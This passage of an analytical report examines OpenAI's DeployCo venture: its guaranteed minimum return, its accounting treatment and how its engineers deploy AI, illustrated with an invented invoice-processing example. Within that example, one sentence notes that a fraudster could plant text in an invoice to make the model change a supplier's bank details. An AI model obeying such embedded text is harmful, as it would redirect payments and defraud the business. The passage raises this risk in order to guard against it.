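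The investors probably can't leave before about May 2031, but may leave then. A person with knowledge of the plans told the Financial Times that the money was "locked up for five years", and Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) reported that backers could exit after five years. Nobody has reported what happens if they want to stay longer. If the 17.5% kept compounding, their minimum return would grow by another $1.6 billion in the sixth year, so OpenAI presumably wanted a right to buy them out.

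It is also unclear whether all 19 partners got the same deal. Vinn and Hu's sources expected that many of the smaller investors would not get board seats or lead roles, and some may not have gotten the minimum return either. Axios did not distinguish between larger and smaller investors. The calculations below assume that the minimum return covers the whole $4 billion.

### What the minimum adds up to

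A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. Without compounding, that adds up to $3.5 billion over five years, so the investors' claim in 2031 would be $7.5 billion. With compounding, each year's return also earns 17.5% in later years, so the claim would be $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or $8.96 billion.

The reports don't specify which is right. Compounding seems more likely, because the Financial Times compared 17.5% with the minimum a private-equity fund might target, and funds normally quote their targets as compound annual rates. Without compounding, $4 billion would become $7.5 billion over five years, a compound return of only 13.4% a year, which would make the comparison rather misleading.

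DeployCo could also pay the $700 million in cash every year, so that nothing compounds. But it raised the money to hire engineers and buy companies, and it would be odd to give $3.5 billion of it back to investors over five years.

The claim would be smaller if investors paid some of the money after launch, since the 17.5% return presumably starts only when an investor pays in. If they paid half at launch and half two years later, the compounded claim in 2031 would be about $7.7 billion.

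### Three possible outcomes

The minimum's value to the investors depends on how DeployCo performs. The table below assumes that they own 28.6% of DeployCo, the return compounds, DeployCo has no debts, and all the money arrived at launch. It also assumes that the investors receive the larger of their minimum and their share of the company. That is the natural meaning of a minimum, though some preferred shares pay the set return and then a share of the remainder.

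| DeployCo's value after five years | 28.6% share | Investors receive if only DeployCo owes the minimum | Investors receive if OpenAI covers any gap | Left in DeployCo for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $1.7 billion | $6 billion | $8.96 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.96 billion | $8.96 billion | $11.0 billion |
| $50 billion | $14.3 billion | $14.3 billion, or less if the cap applies | $14.3 billion, or less if the cap applies | $35.7 billion or more |

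If DeployCo were worth $6 billion, it would have lost 57% of its $14 billion launch value, and the investors would have lost 57% too if they held ordinary shares. Instead, they would make a profit, even without help from OpenAI, because they have first claim on everything DeployCo has. Their $4 billion would become $6 billion, a return of about 8.4% a year. DeployCo's value could fall by 36%, to $8.96 billion, and seniority alone would still deliver the full minimum return.

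In the $20 billion outcome, DeployCo has done reasonably well, and ordinary shares would have earned the investors 7.4% a year. The minimum still raises their payment by $3.2 billion, all of it from OpenAI, which ends up with 55% of the company's value despite owning 71% of the shares.

The investors' share is worth more than their minimum only if DeployCo is worth more than about $31 billion, since 28.6% of $31.4 billion is $8.96 billion. DeployCo would be worth $31.4 billion after five years if it grew by 17.5% a year from its $14 billion launch value. The minimum therefore matters unless DeployCo grows faster than that, which is a demanding standard for a company whose launch price already reflected high expectations. If the minimum return doesn't compound, the threshold is about $26 billion.

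If DeployCo is worth $50 billion, the investors' share is worth $14.3 billion, a return of 29% a year, and the profit cap may start to limit their profit. The level of the cap is unknown, so the caps in the next table are only examples.

| Cap on the investors' annual return | Most they could receive | DeployCo's value when the cap starts to apply | Extra for OpenAI if DeployCo is worth $50 billion |
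|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10.0 billion | $35 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 25% | $12.2 billion | $43 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 30% | $14.9 billion | $52 billion | nothing |

The lower the cap, the more this investment resembles a loan. A 20% cap would be very close to one, because the investors would receive between $9 billion and $10 billion in almost any outcome where somebody could pay them. Their return would depend much more on DeployCo's success if the cap were 40%. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) described the investment as "capped, fixed-yield" and compared it to a credit fund, which is accurate only if the cap is low.

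One small clue is that the person who called 17.5% a floor in April also expected the return to be "much higher", which would make no sense with a cap of 20%. However, the cap was not public then, and OpenAI and the investors may have agreed on it later.

### Who owes the money

If DeployCo ends up worth $6 billion and the investors have a claim only on DeployCo, they would take the whole company and still be about $3 billion short. If they also have a claim on OpenAI, OpenAI would lose its entire stake and owe them the shortfall. With that additional claim, OpenAI would owe the full $8.96 billion if DeployCo became worthless.

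The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year. That understates the worst case because it leaves out the $4 billion investors put in. The annual timing also looks wrong. If the investors collect when they leave, as Axios' account implies, OpenAI may owe nothing until 2031 and then a very large sum at once.

The best evidence suggests that OpenAI guarantees the investors' minimum return. Axios wrote that the gain was "guaranteed by OpenAI", and the Financial Times also named OpenAI as the guarantor. The Next Web's statements that OpenAI would cover a shortfall add little evidence, since they seem to be its own interpretation of other outlets' reporting.

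But journalists don't always use "guaranteed" in its legal sense. OpenAI negotiated DeployCo's terms, so a reporter could easily write that OpenAI had guaranteed a return that only DeployCo has to pay. Vinn and Hu's March wording, in which OpenAI was offering shares with a guaranteed return, is compatible with either company owing the return. Only the contract, or a detailed description of it, would settle the question. OpenAI would probably have to publicly disclose an obligation of this size before listing its shares, but it has pushed the listing back to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

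The question matters even if DeployCo does well, because a valuable company can still be short of cash. Suppose DeployCo is worth $20 billion in 2031 but has spent most of its $4 billion on salaries and acquisitions. It would owe the investors $8.96 billion and not have the cash to pay them. It could borrow, list its own shares or find a buyer, but the most obvious source of money is OpenAI, which could buy the investors out.

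TPG has done deals that ended this way. Its president, Todd Sisitsky, said on the firm's August earnings call that TPG often invests alongside a large company that later acquires the business (transcript in *Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026). He gave two recent examples, the sales of Intersect Power to Google and of OneOncology to the drug distributor Cencora, and said the partners had contemplated both sales from the start. He added that some such partnerships have "very clear structural timeframes". Sisitsky was not talking about DeployCo, but TPG's chief executive said on the same call that the DeployCo investment drew on the firm's experience of structuring corporate partnerships. A buyout by OpenAI after five years would fit this pattern. OpenAI might pay in its own shares, which the investors could probably sell by then.

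The value of OpenAI's promise depends on its ability to pay. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to leaked figures in Garfinkle's *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026), so with similar results it could not pay out of profits. But $8.96 billion is only 0.7% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued the company in November 2026, so OpenAI could raise that amount by issuing new shares with little dilution.

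The guarantee may be worth least when the investors most need it, because OpenAI's fortunes and DeployCo's are closely linked. DeployCo would be most likely to fail if a rival's models became clearly better than OpenAI's or if businesses lost interest in AI altogether, and in both cases OpenAI's own valuation would probably fall sharply too. The guarantee still has value, because DeployCo could also fail for reasons of its own, such as bad management or engineers leaving for better pay elsewhere, and OpenAI could comfortably cover those losses.

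Whether OpenAI guarantees the investors' return also affects whether it would gain by overcharging DeployCo for tokens. If DeployCo is worth between about $9 billion and $31 billion, OpenAI gains nothing by overcharging, because the investors receive $8.96 billion regardless and OpenAI loses as an owner every extra dollar it earns as a supplier. Below about $9 billion, OpenAI still gains nothing if it has to cover the investors' shortfall. Without that guarantee, each extra dollar comes entirely from the investors, so OpenAI would have a strong incentive to charge as much as the contract allowed.

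### How 17.5% compares with other investments

Vinn and Hu gave no figure for what preferred shares usually pay, but on its August call TPG gave some current figures for private credit, which is loans that investment funds make directly to companies.

| Investment | Return | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeployCo's minimum | 17.5% a year | Before the investing firms' fees |
| TPG's fund for lending to midsized companies | 9.9% | One year, after fees |
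| The leveraged loan market (loans to companies with a lot of debt) | About 5.7% | One year, from TPG's comparison with its own fund |
| TPG's first asset-based credit fund | 12% a year | Since the fund began, after fees |

TPG said the 9.9% was among the highest returns for funds of its type, and that the 12% was in the top half of its target range. So DeployCo's minimum is well above what a good private-credit fund pays.

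Fees make the gap smaller than it looks, however. If a private-equity fund charges its investors 1.5% a year and keeps a fifth of the profit, a return of 17.5% would leave those investors with about 13%, only a little more than TPG's asset-based credit fund has paid. Some lending also earns far more. TPG's third Credit Solutions fund, which provides finance in complicated situations, has returned nearly 40% a year since it began.

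Buyout funds target higher returns than credit funds, so 17.5% is unremarkable for them. The guarantee makes the offer attractive because it reduces the risk. A buyout fund that targets 20% expects some of its companies to disappoint, and no one makes up the shortfall when they do.

Whether a 17.5% return is generous therefore depends on who owes it. If only DeployCo does, investors might reasonably want 17.5% or more, even if they are paid first, because DeployCo is a new company with little history and its main assets are employees, who can leave. If OpenAI owes it, the return looks very expensive for a company that had just raised $122 billion. If OpenAI could borrow $4 billion for five years at 10%, for example, it would repay $6.4 billion, about $2.5 billion less than the minimum return requires, and would keep all of DeployCo's profits. OpenAI must have wanted something from the investors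 that a lender could not provide, or had some reason not to borrow.

### Why OpenAI might have offered it

Om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (2026) gave the harshest explanation on the day the 17.5% became public. It argued that OpenAI needs money, that private equity is "the last large pool of capital it can tap", and that no healthy business would offer such terms. It added that Orlando Bravo, who runs the software buyout firm Thoma Bravo, had walked away from the deal.

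This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other fundraising. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment, and no minimum return has been reported for those investors. Om.co responded that only about $25 billion of this was near-term committed capital. But even that is six times what DeployCo raised, and more investors put money into OpenAI afterwards. OpenAI spends money very quickly, but it was not short of willing investors.

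Om.co also argued that the private-equity firms were "picking up the actual cost of the work" of deploying AI. That may be true at first, but if OpenAI guarantees the return, it will eventually bear that cost itself, plus 17.5% a year, unless DeployCo earns enough to cover it.

A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. The investors who bought OpenAI's shares were not buying DeployCo's, and buyout firms had specific doubts about DeployCo. Bravo questioned its long-term profits and said that many of his firm's companies were already using AI tools, a person familiar with the decision told Vinn and Hu. Other investors pointed out that a large buyout firm can deal directly with OpenAI without investing. Firms with these doubts might well have refused ordinary shares at a $10 billion pre-money valuation.

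OpenAI could have met such doubts by lowering the price. Ordinary shareholders would need about 45% of a DeployCo worth $20 billion to receive $8.96 billion, and $4 billion buys that stake only if the pre-money valuation is about $4.9 billion. So the minimum return may have let OpenAI keep a headline price about twice as high, along with a larger share of the gains if DeployCo does very well. On this view, the 17.5% shows that investors wouldn't take ordinary risk at OpenAI's price, but not that OpenAI was desperate for cash.

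Another explanation is that OpenAI was bidding against Anthropic. Both were courting the same small group of buyout firms, and Vinn and Hu presented the 17.5% minimum return as a way to offer a better deal. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told them that there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise" as possible, since a company that has built a customised model into its systems finds it much harder to switch. The reported bar on investing in both ventures is consistent with this explanation, because a firm that can back only one can ask for better terms. The Next Web similarly argued that OpenAI wanted distribution rather than capital.

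Buyout firms joined Anthropic's own venture without being offered a minimum return, so OpenAI may have overpaid. But OpenAI raised more than twice as much, at a much higher valuation, and perhaps could not have done so on Anthropic's terms.

A more serious problem is that the minimum return is a strange way to pay for customers. As far as anyone has reported, an investor earns the 17.5% however many of its companies it brings in. If DeployCo ends up worth $20 billion, the minimum will have cost OpenAI $3.2 billion, or about $650 million a year over five years. A commission on sales would have been easier to justify, unless the separate commercial agreements with some of the investors already tie them to results. OpenAI may have cared more about keeping these firms away from Anthropic than about gaining a particular number of customers, in which case paying them to commit makes more sense.

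The profit cap suggests a third explanation, that OpenAI was confident in DeployCo and sold protection against a failure it did not expect. The investors get a good return in bad and middling outcomes, and OpenAI keeps everything above the cap in the best ones. Vinn and Hu's source on the venture's finances said that OpenAI expected it to become profitable, which is at least consistent with this explanation. Because of the cap, the financial investors would capture less of a spectacular success than under a traditional structure. The Next Web mistakenly wrote that they would capture more.

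Whether this is a good trade for OpenAI depends on the size of the best outcome as well as the level of the cap. Suppose OpenAI guarantees the minimum, the cap is 25% a year, and DeployCo is equally likely to end up worth $6 billion, $20 billion or $50 billion. The investors would receive $10.0 billion on average, compared with $7.2 billion from ordinary shares, so the deal would cost OpenAI $2.8 billion on average. If the best outcome were $100 billion, the investors would still average $10.0 billion, but ordinary shares would have given them $12.0 billion, so OpenAI would be $2 billion better off on average.

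A $100 billion company would be about seven times DeployCo's launch value, so OpenAI would have to be very optimistic to make this trade for the money alone. It may well have been, since AI companies are often optimistic about their own prospects. But the investors had seen the same business plan, and they preferred the guarantee. Most likely, the firms doubted a $10 billion price for a company with a few dozen engineers, OpenAI wanted their money and their portfolio companies before Anthropic got them, and OpenAI found it easier to give a minimum return than a lower valuation. OpenAI would then have asked for the cap in exchange, and how much it got back depends on a number that neither side has published.

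## How DeployCo appears in OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI may also have wanted DeployCo to improve its own accounts. Two people familiar with the talks told Vinn and Hu that a joint venture could absorb the high upfront cost of putting engineers inside customers, easing the pressure on OpenAI's costs before it listed its shares. They said it could also provide "clearer segment reporting" (separate figures for one part of the business), which would help OpenAI make its case to new shareholders. They said the same about Anthropic's venture.

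OpenAI has not published a filing that shows how it accounts for DeployCo. It said on June 8, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document for a share listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). That document remains unpublished, and OpenAI has put off the listing until 2027. The leaked 2025 accounts end before DeployCo existed. Any description of the accounting is therefore inferred from the general rules and the reported terms, and a published prospectus would override it.

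### Why the engineers' costs still reach OpenAI

Under American accounting rules, a company normally consolidates any business it controls, adding all of that business's revenue and costs to its own even if outsiders own part of it. OpenAI says it controls DeployCo, so it very likely consolidates the venture.

OpenAI might not have to consolidate DeployCo if the outside investors had strong enough vetoes. A majority owner can fail the control test if outsiders can block ordinary business decisions, such as the annual budget or the choice of chief executive. DeployCo's investors are more likely to have a veto over a sale of the company or over new senior shares, which would not be enough. If OpenAI guarantees the investors' minimum return, the case for consolidation is stronger, because OpenAI would then bear most of the risk as well as make the decisions.

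Suppose DeployCo earns $500 million from customers in a year and spends $900 million, mostly on engineers. These figures are invented. The table shows what they would add to OpenAI's results if outside investors own 28.6% of DeployCo and share its losses in proportion.

| | OpenAI employs the engineers itself | OpenAI consolidates DeployCo | OpenAI does not consolidate DeployCo |
|---|---|---|---|
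| Revenue | $500 million | $500 million | none |
| Costs | $900 million | $900 million | none |
| Operating loss | $400 million | $400 million | none |
| Loss assigned to outside investors | none | $114 million | not shown |
| Loss left for OpenAI's shareholders | $400 million | $286 million | $286 million, on a single line |

Because OpenAI consolidates DeployCo, its operating loss is the same as it would have been without a joint venture. To remove DeployCo's costs from its operating results, OpenAI would have to give up control. It could then normally also record a large one-off gain, because it would revalue its remaining stake at the market price. While it keeps control, it can't record a gain from selling part of DeployCo to outsiders, according to Deloitte's accounting guide *On the Radar*, so the $10 billion valuation adds nothing to OpenAI's profits or assets.

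Consolidation also cancels sales within the group, so OpenAI can't make its revenue look bigger by selling to DeployCo. If DeployCo spent $100 million of its $900 million on OpenAI's tokens, the group would count only what the final customers paid as revenue, not that $100 million. Similarly, if OpenAI made its $500 million contribution in its own shares, the group's accounts would not count them as an asset.

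The joint venture does change who provides the cash. DeployCo can pay its engineers with the investors' $4 billion, leaving OpenAI's own money for other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that OpenAI burned through $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, the investors' money would cover about three months of OpenAI's cash burn. That is useful, but small compared with the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised. The wages would also still count as cash flowing out of the group's operations.

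Vinn and Hu's sources may have meant only this kind of relief, since "absorb" could refer to who pays. If they meant that the costs would not appear in the results new shareholders see, they were probably wrong, at least for a venture that OpenAI controls.

### How much of the loss goes to outside investors

A noncontrolling interest is the part of a subsidiary's equity that its parent doesn't own. The parent must show how much of the group's profit or loss belongs to the subsidiary's outside owners and how much belongs to its own shareholders.

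OpenAI's accounts already assign very large losses to what appear to be outside owners. Audited documents seen by Zitron (2026) for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show a net loss of $60.35 billion in 2025. Much of it was a $41.55 billion accounting charge that Zitron linked to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI assigned $17.87 billion of the net loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests", leaving $38.53 billion for itself. Zitron described this as removing costs and could not say what it meant, but the labels are close to standard terms for outside owners' stakes. The split did not change the operating loss of $20.92 billion, because companies divide up the loss only after calculating it.

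OpenAI assigned more than a third of its 2025 net loss to outsiders. None of this involved DeployCo, but it shows that assigning losses this way can greatly change a headline figure.

DeployCo's investors might absorb much less. American rules do not prescribe a method for dividing a loss, and Deloitte notes that ownership percentages are often the wrong basis, for instance when a contract splits profits and losses differently, as DeployCo's reported terms do. A common alternative is to calculate what each owner would receive if the company closed at year-end and paid out its assets at their recorded value, then compare the result with the previous year's.

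Suppose DeployCo starts the year with $4.5 billion in cash, of which $4 billion came from investors and $500 million from OpenAI. After the $400 million loss, it has $4.1 billion, but the investors' claim has grown by 17.5% to $4.7 billion.

| How the $400 million loss is divided | Outside investors | OpenAI's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| By ownership share | $114 million loss | $286 million loss |
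| By claims, if only DeployCo owes the minimum return | $100 million gain | $500 million loss |
| By claims, if OpenAI guarantees the minimum return | $700 million gain | $1.1 billion loss |

In the second row, the investors would take all $4.1 billion and OpenAI would lose its $500 million. In the third, OpenAI would also owe them another $600 million. In both cases, OpenAI's shareholders would lose more through the joint venture than the $400 million they would have lost if OpenAI had hired the engineers itself.

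This could reverse later if OpenAI has given no guarantee. If DeployCo lost another $400 million in the second year, the investors would absorb all of it, because OpenAI would have no remaining investment to lose. The joint venture might therefore eventually improve OpenAI's reported bottom line, but only if DeployCo kept losing money and OpenAI did not have to compensate the investors.

### When the investors' stake counts as debt

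The investors hold preferred equity. Where it belongs in the accounts depends mainly on whether DeployCo or OpenAI might have to buy the stake back, rather than on what the contract calls it.

American accounting rules put some stakes in a category between debt and ordinary equity, called temporary equity. According to Deloitte's *9.4 Classification*, a stake belongs there if its holder can choose to exchange it for cash, or if the company must redeem it at a set price on a set date unless the holder first converts it into ordinary shares. If the company must pay whatever happens, the stake is a liability and counts as debt. A stake can also change category. In an example from Deloitte's *4.4 Reclassifications*, a stake becomes a liability once the investor uses a right to demand repayment.

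Nobody has reported how DeployCo's investors would leave after five years, so several outcomes are possible.

| If the contract says that | OpenAI would probably show the stake as |
|---|---|
| Investors can leave only by selling to someone else | Ordinary outside equity |
| Investors may demand cash from 2031 | Temporary equity |
| DeployCo must repay investors in 2031 unless they convert | Temporary equity, until the right to convert expires |
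| DeployCo must repay investors in 2031, with no right to convert | Debt |
| OpenAI must buy the stake in 2031 at a fixed price | Debt |

The last row resembles an example from the accounting standard, reproduced in Deloitte's *7.1 Certain Transactions Involving Noncontrolling Interests*. In the example, a parent owns 80% of a subsidiary and has a contract to buy the other 20% at a fixed price on a future date. The rules treat the parent as if it had already bought the 20% with borrowed money. The parent therefore has no outside owner to share losses with, and it records the yearly increase in what it owes as interest.

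The investors' stake in DeployCo seems most likely to count as temporary equity. The reports suggest that investors may leave after five years but don't have to. They also share in DeployCo's success up to the cap, so the price of their stake isn't fixed. A very low cap would strengthen the argument for treating it as debt. The Next Web warned in May that regulators might eventually take an interest in the venture if it looked like "a quasi-debt instrument".

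OpenAI would have some reason to avoid that label. The Next Web reported that the company had no debt on March 31, because its roughly $665 billion of purchase commitments don't count as debt. Adding $4 billion would hardly change its finances, but it would lose an unusually clean balance sheet just before a listing.

The 17.5% return would generally reduce what belongs to OpenAI's shareholders, whether the stake is classed as debt or temporary equity. If the stake is debt, the return is an interest cost. If it is temporary equity that investors can cash in from 2031, a listed company generally has to raise the stake's recorded value towards the amount it will owe, and the increase comes out of its own shareholders' equity. With compounding, the return would be $700 million in the first year and about $1.3 billion in the fifth. The operating loss, which OpenAI and its investors usually quote,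 would not include the return in either case.

### Separate figures for DeployCo

The argument about segment reporting is more plausible. Consulting usually earns lower margins than software, so a group that reports the two together can make its software look less profitable than it is.

In 2025, OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and spent $7.5 billion on providing its products, for a gross margin of about 43%. Consolidating the hypothetical DeployCo would have lowered that margin to 38% if the whole $900 million had gone on serving customers. By reporting separate figures for DeployCo, OpenAI could show investors that its main business still had a 43% gross margin.

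However, OpenAI doesn't need a joint venture to report a separate segment. Segments follow the way a company's top managers review its business, so a division inside OpenAI could be one. A joint venture also wouldn't automatically produce separate figures. Listed companies must report a segment separately if it makes up at least 10% of revenue, profit or loss, or assets. At OpenAI's current size, DeployCo would need about $5 billion in annual revenue to meet the revenue test. Its $4.5 billion in starting money is also less than a tenth of OpenAI's assets at the end of 2025, which were just over $50 billion, and OpenAI has raised much more since. OpenAI could still choose to report DeployCo separately, and the figures would be easier to produce because DeployCo's outside investors would expect regular accounts.

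Readers of OpenAI's prospectus might learn little about DeployCo if OpenAI chose not to report DeployCo's figures separately. The rules require a total for outside owners, and OpenAI could combine DeployCo's investors with others in that total.

### How large the commitment is for OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown substantially since it agreed to the deal. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, OpenAI lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. If DeployCo pays its engineers partly in shares, the adjusted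 loss would presumably leave out that cost too.

| Amount | Time OpenAI would take to lose the same sum at its third-quarter rate |
|---|---|
| $400 million (DeployCo's loss in the invented year) | 3 days |
| $700 million (one year of the minimum return) | 6 days |
| $1.5 billion (OpenAI's maximum contribution) | 13 days |
| $8.96 billion (the investors' compounded claim in 2031) | 11 weeks |

A yearly cost of $700 million is about 1.4% of OpenAI's $50 billion annualised revenue. The Next Web's concern in April that this was "a significant financial commitment" looks overstated for any single year, but fairer for the lump sum OpenAI may owe in 2031.

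The same figures make it unlikely that OpenAI created DeployCo mainly to improve its results before a listing. Even if DeployCo spent all of the investors' $4 billion in one year and earned nothing, it would add only about 9% to OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, annualized from the third quarter. New shareholders will probably compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion that quarter. The two companies count revenue differently, but moving a few hundred engineers into a joint venture would barely narrow the gap.

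## How the engineers work inside a customer, and how DeployCo earns money

DeployCo mainly sells the time of its forward deployed engineers, who build software inside a customer's organisation. Software companies usually avoid selling time, because they then need more staff to serve each new customer. DeployCo's investors are betting that the engineers will build things that other customers can use too.

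### The job's origins at Palantir

The role of forward deployed engineer began at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses. Palantir called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). One worked on the final assembly line at the aircraft maker Airbus. Others worked at sites whose computers had no connection to outside networks, so they couldn't do the job remotely.

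A forward deployed engineer builds what one customer needs on top of a company's product, while an ordinary product engineer builds that product for all customers and may never meet any of them. As Orosz describes the job, the forward deployed engineer also spends time with the core product team, and so can help fix a weakness that a customer's problem exposed. Management consultants mostly give advice, and consultancies that also write software usually work with other companies' products, which they can't change.

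The boundaries are less clear in practice. Some start-ups lend an engineer to an undecided customer to win the sale, while others treat the engineer as a technical consultant. Engineers who work inside a customer may also be there only part of the time. Palantir expects its engineers to spend about a quarter of their time on site, and the healthcare company Commure estimates up to half.

Job postings for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to figures from the job site Indeed cited in *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's team grew from two engineers to 52 over that year, according to a case study by the software company ZenML. Arnaud Fournier was leading more than 100 engineers before he became DeployCo's technology chief.

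According to ZenML, OpenAI's in-house team picks problems worth tens of millions to low billions of dollars to the customer, and sees itself as a "SWAT team" that gets a first version working, not as long-term support. OpenAI employs solution architects for more conventional advisory work. DeployCo probably can't be as selective if it wants to serve its investors' portfolio companies, because a midsized company seldom has a single problem worth tens of millions. Smaller jobs leave less money for expensive engineers.

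### An engagement, step by step

OpenAI says a typical DeployCo engagement starts with identifying where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and operating teams then help choose a few priority workflows. The engineers design, build, test and deploy a system for each one, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

OpenAI's in-house team usually assigns one to five engineers to a customer, for anything from months to years, according to Colin Jarvis, who runs the team. His figures appear in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. DeployCo's teams are probably similar, since it borrows staff from Jarvis's team.

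In this invented example, a distributor of building supplies receives 240,000 invoices a year. Before paying each one, a clerk spends an average of ten minutes comparing it with the original order and the delivery record. This work takes 40,000 hours a year, which requires 25 full-time clerks and costs $1.5 million.

The finance director wants AI to handle the routine invoices. For the diagnostic, the engineers sit with the clerks for a few weeks and time the work. They find that 70% of invoices match the order and take four minutes each. The other 30% have a problem, such as a missing delivery or an old price, and take 24 minutes each. Automating the routine invoices would therefore save at most 28% of the clerks' hours.

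A mistake found at this stage wastes little work. *OpenAI forward deployed engineer*, a guide from a careers newsletter, warns that many projects fail for reasons unrelated to technology, such as building an impressive prototype for a problem nobody thinks is important.

**Choosing the workflow.** Managers decide that the system should post routine invoices by itself and draft answers to the difficult ones. They leave out disputes with suppliers, which depend on relationships and phone calls. Both sides also agree to measure minutes per invoice, wrong payments, and how often clerks use the drafts. They need to record the starting figures now, because nobody will be able to reconstruct them a year later. OpenAI gives part of this work to technical deployment leads, who turn the business result a customer wants into a technical plan, according to its job advertisement *Manager, Technical Deployment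 Leads (TDL), Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*.

**Design and building.** The model has to read each invoice, find the matching order and delivery, compare prices and quantities, and then either post the invoice or explain the discrepancy. Getting a model to do this for twenty clean examples might take an afternoon, but connecting it to the distributor's records takes much longer. This is because the distributor has bought three smaller firms, each with its own accounting system, and one supplier appears under four different names. If the engineers don't link those names, the model will look for an order under the wrong one and report that the order doesn't exist.

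Access rights are another problem. The system needs to see orders from all three firms, but a clerk at one of them may have no right to see another's prices. The system also shouldn't be able to change a supplier's bank details, because a fraudster could send an invoice with text designed to make the model do that. OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* calls permissions, compliance and old computer systems "core constraints, not edge cases". That seems right, and it helps explain why a better model doesn't do away with the engineers, since somebody at the distributor still has to decide what the model may see.

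**Testing.** The engineers take 1,000 old invoices, ask experienced clerks to agree on the right answer for each, and run the system on them. AI developers call this an evaluation, or eval. Suppose the system gets 95% right. If it posted every invoice by itself, it would make 12,000 mistakes a year, compared with 4,800 for the clerks, who get 2% wrong. So the engineers let it post only the invoices where the order, delivery and price all agree. These are 60% of the total, and the system gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 720 a year. At their usual error rate, the clerks would get 2,880 of the same invoices wrong.

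OpenAI's engineers followed a similar method at the tractor maker John Deere, where they reviewed hundreds of real examples with experts and built custom evaluations for a system that advises farmers. At BBVA, one of them suggested using AI agents to check other agents' work. But an evaluation only tests the cases it includes, so if last year's invoices include no foreign suppliers, a good score is little evidence of how the system will handle the first invoice from one.

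The system first runs for a month without posting anything, so the clerks can compare its answers with their own. The distributor then turns it on at one of the three firms, and later at all three. If everything works, the yearly savings look like this.

| Type of invoice | Number a year | Minutes each before | Minutes each after | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, posted by the system | 144,000 | 4 | 0 | 9,600 |
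| Routine, checked by a clerk | 24,000 | 4 | 2 | 800 |
| Difficult, with a draft answer | 72,000 | 24 | 14 | 12,000 |
| All invoices | 240,000 | 10 on average | 4.4 on average | 22,400 |

The 22,400 hours equal the work of 14 clerks, who cost $840,000 a year. More than half of the saving comes from the drafts, which the clerks can choose not to use. A clerk who has seen two bad drafts may go back to checking every invoice from scratch. If the clerks ignore half of the drafts, the saving falls to $615,000. The clerks also have a reason not to help, because the distributor saves money only if it employs fewer of them or gives them other useful work.

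OpenAI's own results are mostly better on adoption. Its engineers improved efficiency by 20–50% and had 98% adoption at the bank Morgan Stanley, according to ZenML's summary of Jarvis's account. The invented distributor would save 56% of its clerks' hours if they used every draft and 41% if they ignored half. OpenAI presumably chose its best examples, and nobody has published the failures.

Outsiders doubt that engineers alone can handle the human side of changing a business. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued that AI companies are technically strong but can't discuss such changes in depth with boards and senior executives, Zhao reported. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards. Chandrasekaran is probably right about an engineer who has spent ten years writing software, but less so about DeployCo as a whole, because its owners include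 McKinsey and several firms whose business is running companies.

Somebody also has to maintain the system after the engineers leave, because suppliers change their invoices and OpenAI replaces its models. In a programme for large companies, OpenAI pairs DeployCo's engineers with the customer's own staff, who are meant to take over and extend the work. A bank with hundreds of programmers can do that, but the distributor may have only two or three and would probably need to pay DeployCo or somebody else for support.

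### Where the engineers come from

DeployCo got most of its workforce by buying companies. The first was Tomoro, whose roughly 150 engineers and "deployment specialists" had worked for customers such as the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell.

The Tomoro purchase has very probably closed. In May it still needed regulatory approval, and Tomoro's lawyers, Travers Smith, described it as subject to closing conditions. But OpenAI's British competition lawyers, Slaughter and May, have since written in an undated notice that the purchase "brought" the 150 people into DeployCo. They worked on the approvals, so they probably used the past tense deliberately.

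It is less clear whether DeployCo has completed its second purchase, Northslope, an AI firm whose founders came from Palantir. DeployCo agreed to buy it in July 2026 for an undisclosed price, subject to regulatory approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Later that month 赵 wrote as if the deal were done, but journalists often describe agreed purchases that way. Neither company appears to have announced that the deal has closed.

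Northslope's size is also uncertain. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) says it would add hundreds of engineers, but the Axios report that Dina was summarising said only that the deal would bring DeployCo's total to hundreds. Since Tomoro brings 150 people and OpenAI some more, Northslope might need to add only a few dozen to reach that total. Even then, DeployCo would have more engineers than Anthropic's venture, which had about 160 in August, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

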